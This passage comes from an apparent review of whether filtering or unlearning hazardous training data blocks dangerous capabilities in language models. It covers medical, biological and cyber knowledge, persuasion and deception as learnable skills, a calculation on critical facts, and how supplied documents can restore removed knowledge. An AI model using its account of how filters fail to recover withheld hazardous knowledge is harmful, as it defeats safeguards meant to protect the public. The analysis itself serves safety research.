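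The other teams had suggested that a model needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies only to propensities, which don't require precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford's results support the distinction, because their models learned to refuse medical questions better with token filtering than without it. Removing toxic text had sometimes made models harder to control, but removing medical knowledge didn't.

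Persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction, because it is a skill rather than a tendency but doesn't depend on a body of specialist facts. Deception involves both a willingness to mislead and the skill to do it convincingly. A model could learn these skills from novels, advertisements, court arguments and everyday conversations, and most of that text has no marker that a filter could use. A model also learns from the same text how to write well and understand what people want.

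The nearest measurements are the influence scores for social reasoning. Matlin and colleagues found that support for it was spread over many topics and formats, and that unlearning the 200 most influential documents on a topic reduced the model's performance only slightly more than unlearning random ones did. The test covered people's motives and reactions, which a persuader has to understand, but not persuasion itself. A direct experiment would remove text about manipulation, retrain the model and measure how often it changes people's minds. Without that experiment, the verdict on persuasion rests mainly on how common the relevant text is.

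### Can a few critical facts block a whole skill?

A forget set wouldn't need to cover all of a skill if the skill failed without one of its parts. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly with this in mind, reasoning that an attack with several components becomes less of a threat if the model doesn't know about those components.

A simple calculation gives this argument some support. Suppose a task needs five facts and a model has a 90% chance of knowing each one. If the facts are independent, it knows all five 59% of the time. A leaky filter that lowers each probability to 70% captures only 0.22 of the knowledge of single facts. But the model then knows all five only 17% of the time, so the filter has captured 0.72 of the ability to do the task unaided.

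The small world that Huang and colleagues built works similarly, because following a chain of relations requires every fact in the chain. One task in the laboratory trial was something like a natural test. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. The final step of this task was the only one of the 22 steps where the model group didn't do better. Bad information seems to have cancelled the models' advantage, although with so few successes this could be chance.

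Even then, the participants with models did about as well as people with only the internet. Removing a critical fact can stop a model from contributing to a task, but a person may still be able to look the fact up. If there are several ways to reach the same goal, the developer has to know them all and include a fact necessary to each in the forget set. This seems more achievable for a particular pathogen than for a computer network, where AISI's models found attack paths that nobody had planted.

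### Can supplied documents replace what a filter removed?

The opposing argument is that a model with good general reasoning doesn't need hazardous text in its training data, because it can read the relevant documents when needed. The open-book test supports this for facts, since the filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the abstract. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, because the same kind of model scored close to chance on the fill-in questions without documents.

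Supplying documents may not be enough. In the laboratory trial, participants with unfiltered models could also search the internet, and almost none of them finished the core tasks. An attacker must first find the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material on a truly hazardous subject could be a significant obstacle, given the resources needed to develop a harmless proxy. Filtering is therefore likely to help more with facts that are hard to find than with those that turn up in a quick search.

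They also see a use for a filtered model's ability to draw on documents it is given about topics removed from its training data. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could let trusted virologists connect it to a restricted library of papers, while everyone else uses the same model without the library. This wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because its users can connect it to whatever documents they have.

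Software exploitation is the hardest case for filtering, because a model can get much of the missing information from the system it is attacking. It can send a request, see the response and try again within seconds, as the models did in AISI's tests. In biology, each such experiment takes materials, equipment and often days of skilled manual work.
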